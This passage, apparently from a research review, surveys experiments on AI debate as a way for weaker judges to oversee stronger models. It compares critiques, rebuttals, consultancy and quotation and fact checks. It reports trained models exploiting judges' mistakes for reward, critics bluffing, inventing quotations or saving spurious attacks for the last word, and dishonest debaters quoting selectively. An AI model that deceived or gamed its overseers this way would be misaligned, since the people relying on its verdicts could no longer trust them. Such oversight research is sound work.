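Repeating the judgement improved accuracy more than lengthening the debate did. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate three times and the majority verdict was used, accuracy rose by about 4 points. Letting a judge model question the debaters between rounds didn't help.

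Kenton and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 with nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Cutting the debate from three turns per side to one made no significant difference, though they used only 128 questions from each set and could have missed a gain of two or three points. They call this result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but add that trained debaters might learn to use later turns better. The order of speaking also made no significant difference.

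Different models also debated each other with opening statements only. Every model was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer, so the truth had some advantage even without replies.

### A critic who reads the answer first

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection, all of which the judge could see in full. A program is right if it passes hidden tests. In the puzzles, the solver works out from examples how one grid turns into another, then has to predict every cell of a new grid.

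A proposer model wrote an answer. A critic, usually a copy of the same model, read it, said whether it agreed and gave its reasons. Both then made two more speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge also decided the same questions with less to read. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own answer. The published error rates give these judge accuracies:

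| Debater / judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% |
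| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% |

For the first three pairs, the critic's opening raised the judge's accuracy by 10 to 17 points over seeing the answer alone. The later speeches changed accuracy by less than a point. Since the opening was a reply to the answer, the experiment supports allowing one reply but gives no reason to allow more.

Elasky and colleagues report their main results in macro-F1, a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. For each kind of answer, it combines the share the judge finds with how often the judge is correct when it claims to have found one, then averages the two results. If 74 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 43%. For the first three pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was 14.0, 15.7 and 14.0 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The third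 gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The other two pairs showed no significant difference.

More text from the proposer's side did not help the judges the way a critic did. With a second consultant, who wrote and defended an answer independently, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller Qwen judge did worse.

The later speeches left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged on the first three pairs. The published counts show how many they corrected and spoiled on all five:

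| Judge | Questions | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 119 | 4 | 3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 14 | 22 | −0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 37 | 26 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 988 | 67 | 65 | +0.2 |
| All | 3,185 | 123 | 116 | +0.2 |

Chance alone could put the total off by about a point in either direction, a much smaller margin of error than in the human experiments.

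The later speeches had a large effect on the last judge's decisions, although its net gain in accuracy was near zero. They turned 104 of its rejections into acceptances and only 28 of its acceptances into rejections. It accepted wrong answers on 14.9% of questions, up from 11.1%, and rejected right ones on 7.5%, down from 11.4%. If accepting a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a right one, as Elasky and colleagues argue, these speeches did harm.

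Some mistakes after a full debate were not caused by a persuasive opponent. In one, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it over a bug that the program explicitly guarded against. The judge had instructions to check the program independently and to find a concrete failing input before rejecting it. Elasky and colleagues suspect that these instructions encouraged the judge to invent a failing input.

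Full debate also cost one and a half to four times as much per question as stopping after the critic's opening.

### Objections the judge has to check

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only the pairs in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough. Where debate helped, the judge's score with a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own. The critic's opening speech had apparently given the judge most of the information the critic had, so later speeches could add little.

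Second, the judge has to check the critic's objection, not just summarise it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a program meant to build a tree with n points and a given total. The total is found by counting the points in the branch that starts at each point, including that point, and adding up the counts. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program treated only totals below n as too small. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge tried three points and a total of 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

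In another case, the code was wrong only when its input was 0. The critic said so, but the judge wrote a table that gave the code a special rule for 0, which it did not have. The judge could have settled the matter by working through a few lines of code. It would probably have responded the same way to another speech from the critic.

When the judges in the first three pairs reached a correct verdict, they had done some checking of their own at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of cases after a consultancy but in only 31% after a debate. Qwen3-4B had done so in 67% of cases after a consultancy and 53% after a debate. Claude Opus made these classifications from a sample of transcripts, and nobody reviewed them by hand.

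Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that asking judges to reason before answering either had no effect on their accuracy or lowered it. They suspected that weak judges were replacing the debaters' reasoning with worse reasoning of their own. Both findings can be true if a judge's own reasoning helps mainly when it tests a specific objection.

With only five pairs, it is hard to tell which condition matters more, particularly since both failed on the same two pairs. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable. But another test supports the first condition. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the stronger judge needed less help. Full debate never scored higher than the critic's opening alone with either judge, whether the instructions were the original or the simpler ones.

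### When the critic agrees

One objection is that the proposer and critic weren't assigned opposing sides. The critic could agree with the proposer's answer, leaving nothing to rebut, and the instructions for the programming problems described the exchange as a collaborative review in which both could win.

According to the published figures, the critic agreed with the proposer in 68 to 82% of debates, depending on the pair. For the three pairs that gained, that leaves about 282 disputed debates out of 1,215. The later speeches changed 44 verdicts, which is under 4% of the whole set, or 16% of the disputed debates if every change came from one of those. The judge's two verdicts therefore matched so often partly because the models seldom disagreed. But the later speeches still showed no large benefit, because they made 25 correct verdicts wrong and corrected only 19.

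Elasky and colleagues argue that letting the critic agree makes the comparison with consultancy fairer, since nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong. They also argue that it discourages invented objections. On the programming problems, critics wrongly rejected a correct program in 3 to 11% of all debates even though they were free to accept it. In one case, a critic left out a step while tracing a program by hand. The proposer's rebuttal pointed to the missing step, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

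They accept that their two conditions don't correspond exactly to debates with assigned sides. Such debates always contain a dispute, so a rebuttal has more chances to help, but also more chances to mislead, because one side must always argue for a wrong answer.

### Judges who start out mostly right

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same kind of three-round debates that had helped people, and measured their accuracy before and after reading:

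| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Two other small open models also lost accuracy, though not significantly.

Most of these judges started out far more accurate than the people in the study. If debates had turned their wrong verdicts right and their right verdicts wrong at the same rates as for people, a judge that began at 85% would have fallen to about 77%. Claude Sonnet 4's result was close to that, but GPT-5.2 improved from almost the same starting accuracy. A judge's initial accuracy therefore isn't enough to predict whether a debate will help it.

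When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief about the topic, debates mostly strengthened that belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Debates corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro more often, and its accuracy across true and false beliefs combined rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. Seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. The debaters gave no new speeches during these discussions, so the results provide little evidence about the value of a rebuttal.

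### Advisers who can change their minds

A debater with an assigned side can't concede, however good the opponent's reply is. Jiang, Chen and colleagues removed this restriction in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They used 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two models gave different answers and one of them was right. The models look for the exact point on which they disagree, and after each exchange either may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns.

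Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate, in which each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. Guessing at random between the two answers would have been right 50% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also had the two models argue for five turns each without seeing the other's arguments. Comparing this with debate comes close to isolating the effect of replies. These are averages over two pairs of advisers and two judges:

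| Questions | No replies | Debate | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 57% | 71% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many fields) | 59% | 52% | 66% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hardest) | 55% | 38% | 49% |
| All | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive methods generally beat independent advice, but debate did worse in 8 of the 12 combinations of questions, advisers and judge. The loss was largest on the hardest questions, where a weak judge presumably had the most trouble following the exchange. Replies may not be the only cause, because the debaters also had instructions to compete.

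Joint search succeeded mainly because the two advising models in effect decided the answer for the judge. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The replies worked by changing the advisers' answers. GPT-4o switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 50% of its decisions, but from the right answer to a wrong one in 36%.

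Trusting the better adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than joint search. Joint search also lost its advantage over debate with stronger judges, who did about 3 points better with debate. The method assumes that both advisers are honest. If one is trying to mislead the judge and the other gives in, the judge doesn't hear the objection they most need to hear.

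### Hearing a reply and expecting one

None of these experiments compares second speeches of equal length written with and without sight of the opponent's opening. In the tests by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, longer debates also gave the judge more words and more chances to see evidence. Both should have favoured the longer debates, so the lack of a gain is harder to dismiss. When debaters are not trained to win, another round after a good first criticism seems to add roughly nothing to the judge's accuracy at the time of judging, and it can make a weak judge less accurate.

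That estimate covers only the effect of reading the reply. In Elasky and colleagues' programming experiments, the models wrote their openings after learning that a discussion would follow. Expecting a challenge may have made them more careful, and hiding the later speeches from the judge couldn't undo that. To measure this effect, researchers would have to tell some debaters that nobody will answer them, then compare their openings with those of debaters who expect a reply.

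## Reply turns when debaters are optimised to win

The later speeches in Elasky and colleagues' debates rarely changed a verdict, but nobody was training those debaters. When verdicts serve as training rewards, a speech can affect what a model learns even if the judge would have reached the same verdict without it. The relevant measure is then how often the proposer's first answer is right after training. Kenton and colleagues keep only that answer when the model is deployed, discarding the critique and everything after it.

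In a training setup tested in 2026, a judge model votes on each answer eight times, and the proposer's reward is the share of votes it wins. Suppose the proposer writes one right and one wrong answer to the same problem, and each wins 6 of the 8 votes. Training then favours neither. After a critique and a rebuttal, the right answer wins 7 votes and the wrong one 5. The majority still accepts both, so judge accuracy is still 50%, but training now makes right answers more common. The votes could also shift towards the wrong answer without changing judge accuracy.

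### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. The critic's reward was the share of votes the proposer lost. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, didn't learn during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

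The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly. These are the highest accuracies the proposer reached on problems it hadn't trained on:

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who read the answer alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who read the answer and a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

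The critic added 2.1 percentage points, or about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak is higher with a critic. They admit this is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

They consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Someone training a model on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays at its peak accuracy is much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right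 moment.

Some of this stability may have come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's answers. Slower learning could delay exploitation as well as progress, although it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

Giving the judge a second answer didn't work as well as giving it a critique. In a preliminary experiment, the judge read two answers side by side, and the answer it preferred earned the reward. The proposer learned to exploit this judge even faster than it exploited a judge that read a single answer. The setup is roughly a debate that stops after the opening statements, except that both answers could be wrong.

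### When the rebuttal helped

In preliminary runs with the same judge, letting the proposer rebut the critique brought no advantage. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this judge, a critique kept the verdicts closer to the truth for longer and made the proposer more accurate, and adding a rebuttal improved both further. A proposer trained under the weakened judge with a critique and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained under the standard judge with a critique alone.

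Two of the published debates suggest why. In one, the proposer had to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. It correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic objected that the proposer had mishandled the case where the first term is zero. The standard judge worked through that case, found that the proposer had dealt with it and rejected the objection. A rebuttal would only have repeated what the judge had already worked out.

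The other debate had a weakened judge. The problem was to find x and y such that y is three-quarters of x and xʸ = yˣ, and the proposer's answer was right again. The critic named no mistake and only urged the judge to look closely at a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the answer in a few sentences. The proposer missed the best point, that the solution doesn't depend on the derivative because anyone can check x = 256/81 and y = 64/27 by substitution. The debate doesn't show whether the judge would have rejected the answer without the rebuttal.

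Answering the critic may be only part of why the rebuttal helped the weakened judge. The rebuttal also gave the proposer the last word, which may have offset the judge's tendency to believe whatever the critic said. The judge was told to ignore who spoke last, but it may not have done so. Training was also split among three turns instead of two, so the first answer received about a third of it instead of half, which could again have slowed exploitation.

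### A critic with the last word

Who spoke last also mattered in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the proposer became more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The critic always spoke last, and in the version that gave the proposer a rebuttal, it learned to save its attack for the final speech, which the proposer could not answer. The judge rejected more and more correct answers. The courts' rule against new points in a final speech is meant to prevent this tactic.

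The proposer can improve under such a judge as long as the critic defeats wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose right answers used to win 7 of 8 votes and now win 2, while wrong answers used to win 5 and now win 1. The judge now rejects nearly everything, but right answers still win more votes. Because the gap has halved from 2 votes to 1, learning may be slower, and it would stop if the critic defeated right and wrong answers equally often.

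Wells and colleagues' results come from single runs on mathematics problems that the proposer could already mostly solve. Kenton and colleagues think the proposer's ability on these problems is why the team had to handicap the debaters by limiting the length of their reasoning. The two experiments also used different models and prompts, so comparing them can't show how much harm came from the critic having the last word.

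### Word limits and what the debaters wrote

Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critic too. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words for critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty that increased the further a turn ran over. The proposer's first answer and both sides' hidden reasoning had no limit. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally won too easily. In preliminary runs without a limit, accuracy collapsed during training. The researchers believe that, with current models, a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

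A short critique can still be decisive. In one problem, two sums had to total 8, and the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of their product. The proposer chose a value for the first sum that no positive numbers could produce. The critic explained this within its 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer. But a subtler mistake may take longer to explain, so a word limit meant to prevent padding can also leave the critic too little room to make a good case.

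In the later turns, the critic pointed out real gaps in the proposer's reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and relied on emphatic language. Under the weakened judge it mostly bluffed, and the proposer's rebuttals became emphatic and accusatory too. Kenton and colleagues call the better verdicts in these debates a tentative sign that extra turns help, but acknowledge that neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

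Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct answers, and early in training the critic often did. But its reward was higher when the judge rejected the answer, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. A critic that is free to agree, as in Elasky and colleagues' debates, would probably also learn to concede less if its reward depended on the proposer losing.

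Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because they care only about whether the proposer's first answer is right. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney", whose job is to make the strongest case regardless of guilt. One of their tests partly supports this view. When they instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic. Their argument applies to debate as a training method, but it gives no reason to trust the transcript of such a debate as an explanation of the answer.

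### The best of ten answers

A full training run is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection as a stand-in. A model writes N answers to a question, and the one the judge scores highest counts as its answer. Training makes highly rated answers more common over many steps, while selection does so at once and leaves the model unchanged. For example, a random draw from 50 answers picks the top-rated one 2% of the time. Keeping the best of ten random draws raises that to 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or 18%.

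The same method can strengthen the other turns, by keeping the critique that lowers the proposer's score the most or the rebuttal that raises it the most. Arcadia Alignment generated 50 answers to each question, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals of each critique. That makes over 52,000 texts per question, at a cost of about $500. The main experiment therefore had only 28 questions, all of which the debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly at most 60% of the time. They came from three collections:

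- LiveCodeBench, which contains competitive programming problems
- ARC-AGI-1, which contains puzzles about transforming coloured grids
- miniF2F, which contains mathematical theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose software can check a proof

When the judge read only the proposer's answers, selecting the ones it liked best made the programs less accurate, although it raised the accuracy of the puzzle answers by about 20 points. Adding a critique generally improved accuracy. A rebuttal raised it further on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where it also made the judge more likely to accept the proposer's answer, evidently even when the proof was faulty. One possible reason is that the judge couldn't run the Lean software, so it had to rely on the proposer's claim that a command worked. The instructions also forbade the proposer to concede, even when its proof was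 wrong.

To test whether the gains came simply from using more computing, the researchers gave the proposer extra thinking, up to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal combined, and let the judge read the answer alone. Debate did better on the programs and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs. The comparison is useful for deciding how to use a computing budget, but it doesn't isolate the value of replying, because the judge still had more to read in the debates.

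A check on 30 randomly chosen questions showed the same general pattern, with a larger benefit from rebuttals on the puzzles. The evidence still covers few questions, and in the main experiment the judge had to answer with a single "yes" or "no". Letting the judge reason first made little difference on the programming problems, except to improve the results without a critic.

Best-of-N selection also treats each question separately, whereas a model in training can learn a trick on one question and use it on thousands of others. Kenton and colleagues found signs that persuading a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, a proposer rewarded for correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller for a proposer rewarded by the judge. Selection may therefore underestimate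 how quickly exploitation of the judge spreads.

### Whether the critic has to learn too

Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the strongest critiques or rebuttals made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy, and that an ordinary critic that followed its instructions was enough. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that weren't trained alongside the proposer were no better than no critic, and sometimes worse.

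Both findings may be right. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn what a fixed critic misses, so the critic has to adapt to remain useful. Choosing among ten answers puts much less pressure on the critic. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the weaker one.

In a follow-up, one of the researchers separated two ways that having many critiques could help. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but choosing the most damaging critique helped very little, except on programming problems when a rebuttal was included. A designer who has room for more text might therefore gain more from several independent critiques of the first answer than from a longer exchange about one of them.

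Stronger critiques of programs helped when the critic could find an input on which the program failed. In one problem, the program had to calculate the average number of steps a walker needs to visit every point of a star, starting at the centre and moving at random between neighbouring points. For a star with two arms, each one step long, the program gave 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge thought the program was 59% likely to be right. In a stronger critique, the critic said the correct figure was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

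The correct figure is 5. The walker reaches one end on the first step and returns on the second, then needs 3 more steps on average to reach the other end. The stronger critique was right that the program failed but wrong about the number. If the proposer had been allowed to reply, it could have pointed out the critic's mistake and perhaps persuaded the judge to accept a faulty program.

Knowing the truth isn't enough to make a critic persuasive. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify answers as right or wrong, using the correct answers as the reward, and it learned to do this well. Another critic, trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. Guan and Hou matched the rewards to the theory when they trained a prover and an estimator, but still found that the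 incentives were misaligned.

### Opponents who never reply

An earlier experiment tested more directly whether refutation helped the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to argue about stories that the judge couldn't see. Each side wrote an opening and one reply. Training the debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, although the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, didn't change.

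They compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, whose advocates had learned to persuade the judge without an opponent:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last came from letting judges hear and compare both sides. The other two include any benefit from replies, but also the effect of training against an opponent. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to give only one speech each, judges were just as accurate as with two speeches each. The researchers found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts.

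The refutations may have been too weak to help. In one published transcript, about why a family in a story is travelling, each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words and says that the story never mentions the motive the other side claims. A judge who can't see the story can't easily tell which accusation is right. More specific refutations might have helped.

The one-speech debates also produced a result that doesn't depend on the quality of rebuttals. Judges see the same kind of transcript whether they read one speech from each of two debaters or one from each of two consultants, and the advocates differ only in how they were trained. Debaters were rewarded for how their speeches compared with an opponent's, while consultants' speeches only had to be convincing by themselves. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with the debaters at every stage,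 except that the difference from the final version of the consultants wasn't statistically significant.

NYU's Alignment Research Group, where the three researchers worked, had explained in a preliminary report how this could happen. A debater who will be compared with an opponent has a reason to answer likely objections in advance, even if nobody gets to reply. In that early work, however, stronger advocates improved judge accuracy just as much without debate training. In the later experiment with two speeches, the trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters had apparently learned to present better evidence, which helped the judge whether or not anyone replied.

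## Checking quotes and facts

A quotation is good evidence only if it is genuine, and a judge who can't see the story can't check. Suppose the dishonest debater invents a line in which a ship's captain says, "I burned the letter." The honest debater can reply that no such line exists, but this takes up part of a speech, and the judge still has only one debater's word against the other's. Software that searches the story can check whether the line is there without giving either debater another turn. Debaters who know about the search in advance also have less reason to invent quotations.

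But the same software can make a misleading argument more convincing. If a ship's captain in the story says, "I burned the letter, or so I told the crew," the dishonest debater can quote only the first four words to support a false claim, and the software will show the judge that the quotation is genuine. Holland and colleagues warn that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it, and an official mark may strengthen this effect.

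### How the quote checker works

The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments had to label their quotations. Software then checked whether each quotation appeared word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization.

| What the debater writes | Mark | Should the judge trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled quotation that matches the story | Verified | Yes |
| A labelled quotation that doesn't match | Unverified | No |
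| A quotation without a label | None | No |

The debaters saw the checker's marks before their next speech. They were also instructed to point out when an opponent had offered no direct quotations, so they could use the marks in their replies.

Exact matching can reject honest quotations and accept misleading ones. A similar tool that Anthropic used in 2023 marked a quotation as unverified even if the debater had only made a harmless slip, so an honest debater can lose good evidence over one wrong word. Software that ignores punctuation would accept the question "The captain lied?" quoted as the statement "The captain lied." It would also accept a genuine line from a character who is lying.

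Khan and colleagues revised the AI judges' instructions because the judges still sometimes believed unverified quotations. A designer could instead have the software delete every quotation that fails the check. This would work even if the judge ignored its instructions, but it would also delete accidental misquotations by the honest debater. In the debates judged by people, the honest debater's unverified quotations contributed to none of the wrong verdicts, but those debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which mostly quoted accurately.

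### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations mattered, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both. They kept the arguments in their other experiments because people find such debates more natural to read.

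The debaters who could only quote could still answer one quotation with another, but they couldn't explain what was wrong with the opponent's case. Debaters' explanations apparently did the judge more harm than good, at least when the answer could be found in a story. In Parrish and colleagues' earlier experiment with people, adding written arguments to quotations also slightly lowered accuracy.

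This test doesn't measure how much the checker itself helps, because taking away the quotations removed both the story's words and the marks showing they were genuine. To separate their effects, experimenters would have to let debaters quote freely in every debate and show the marks to only half of the judges.

A quote checker does not replace an opponent. Consultants had the same tool, but dishonest ones could still quote selectively, and human judges were less accurate in consultancies than in debates.

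Quotations can't settle every question about a story either. In 26% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference or a guess. In those cases, the honest debater has to explain how the evidence fits together.

### When the judge can see everything

These results come from debates with an information gap, in which each verified quotation can give the judge new information. Khan and colleagues had less success when the judge could see the whole question. When copies of GPT-4 debated ten sets of questions, a GPT-4 judge did worse on nine of the ten sets than a single model answering alone. A weaker judge, Claude 2, also gained nothing from hearing GPT-4 debate.

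The researchers therefore limit their conclusions to debates where debaters can offer verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could make up an entire alternative story. They expect other subjects to need other kinds of checks, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

A text search can still be useful when nothing is hidden. It would have exposed the quotations made up by the critic in Kenton and colleagues' study, but not the critic's false claims that the solver had misread the problem, because matching words can't show whether the solver understood it.

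Running the code is a more powerful check for computer programs. In Elasky and colleagues' debate about a program that failed on an input of 0, running it with 0 would have settled the dispute. The critic was still useful because someone had to suggest trying 0.

### A few checks can be worse than none

In April 2026 a researcher tested debates in which the judge could check facts instead of quotations. The debates were about three fictional worlds, each with a page-long description that only the debaters could read. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economic position relative to another's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions three times, with three speeches per side in each debate.

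After reading a finished debate, the judge could choose some of the factual claims and ask a checker whether the description supported them. The checker was another copy of the same model, and its possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not addressed". The stronger judge was also a copy of this model, while the weaker judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won:

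| Checks allowed | Stronger judge | Weaker judge | Debates per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% | 318 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% | 318 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% | 318 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% | 318 |
| 20 | 0.0% | – | 39 |

Without checks, the stronger judge was wrong in 6 of the 318 debates, so checks could correct at most 6 verdicts but could spoil 312. With one check, the judge was wrong in 28. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase, because the judge decided the same debates each time. Even if the check corrected all 6 mistakes and spoiled 28 other verdicts, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries if each change were equally likely to go either way. The true probability is somewhat higher, because the three debates on each question aren't fully independent.

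The evidence is weaker for the other judge. Its wrong verdicts rose from 59 to 68 with one check, which could easily be chance, and to 83 with two checks.

The perfect score with 20 checks doesn't show that many checks are better than none. If the dishonest side still had a 1.9% chance of winning each debate, it would lose all 39 about half the time. The researcher gave 20 checks only to the stronger judge, because the weaker one ran out of room for the text.

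The researcher then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main causes:

- The judge checked a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater, and the checker said it was false. This accounted for about 60% of the stronger judge's new mistakes.
- The judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and took the checker's "yes" as support for the wrong answer. This accounted for about 80% of the weaker judge's new mistakes.

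In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said it had paid but didn't mention a dispute. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater look like a liar.

A better checker might therefore have avoided much of the damage. The researcher thinks this first problem has more to do with the design of the experiment than with debate, but it probably doesn't explain all of the damage. If the 60% figure also applies to the debates with one check, removing those mistakes would leave 11 to 15 wrong verdicts, still more than the original 6.

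Confirming an irrelevant claim can mislead a judge even if the checker makes no mistakes. In the blockade debate, the dishonest side could point out that the rival state still controlled the passes. If the checker confirmed this, a careless judge might conclude that the blockade had failed, even though the rival had lost 60% of its toll revenue.

Nobody could respond to the checks, because the debate was already over. The honest debater might have needed only one more sentence to explain that the text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, or that control of the passes didn't make up for the lost tolls.

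### Choosing the one fact to check

Economists have worked out how a judge should use a single check. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model (*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, 2004), a speaker makes a request, and a listener who can verify only one fact has to accept or reject it. In one of their examples, a job applicant has had two similar jobs, and an employer has time to interview only one of the applicant's previous employers.

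Suppose the applicant's performance in each of the two jobs is scored from 0 to 100, with every combination of scores equally likely. The employer wants to hire anyone whose average is at least 50. The applicant knows both scores and will say whatever helps them get hired.

| How the employer decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Always check the first job, require 50 | 25% |
| Ask for both scores, check one at random | 25% |
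| Let the applicant choose the job to check, require 50 | 25% |
| Let the applicant choose the job to check, require about 67 | 16.7% |

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better than the last one. Applicants will choose the job in which they did better, and the higher requirement allows for this. For the same reason, a judge should give less weight to a verified fact that an advocate has picked than to the same fact picked at random. The weaker Llama judge seems to have made no such allowance when it treated any confirmed claim as a point for the side that had made it.

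Sometimes an unpredictable check works better than a fixed rule. Suppose Alice claims that at least two of three studies favour a drug, and the judge has time to read one. Each study is equally likely to be favourable or not, which gives eight equally likely combinations. The first three rows below follow from Glazer and Rubinstein's model, and the last row adds an opponent who has read all three studies:

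| How the judge decides | Wrong decisions in 8 cases |
|---|---|
| Believe Alice without checking | 4 |
| Always read the first study | 2 |
| Alice names two favourable studies, the judge reads one at random | 1.5 |
| Alice names two favourable studies, Bob chooses which one the judge reads | 0 |

If Alice has only one favourable study, she has to name at least one unfavourable study too. A judge who checks one of the two at random misses it half the time, so the three such cases produce 1.5 mistakes on average. Bob can always direct the judge to the unfavourable study. If Alice is telling the truth, whichever study he chooses will pass.

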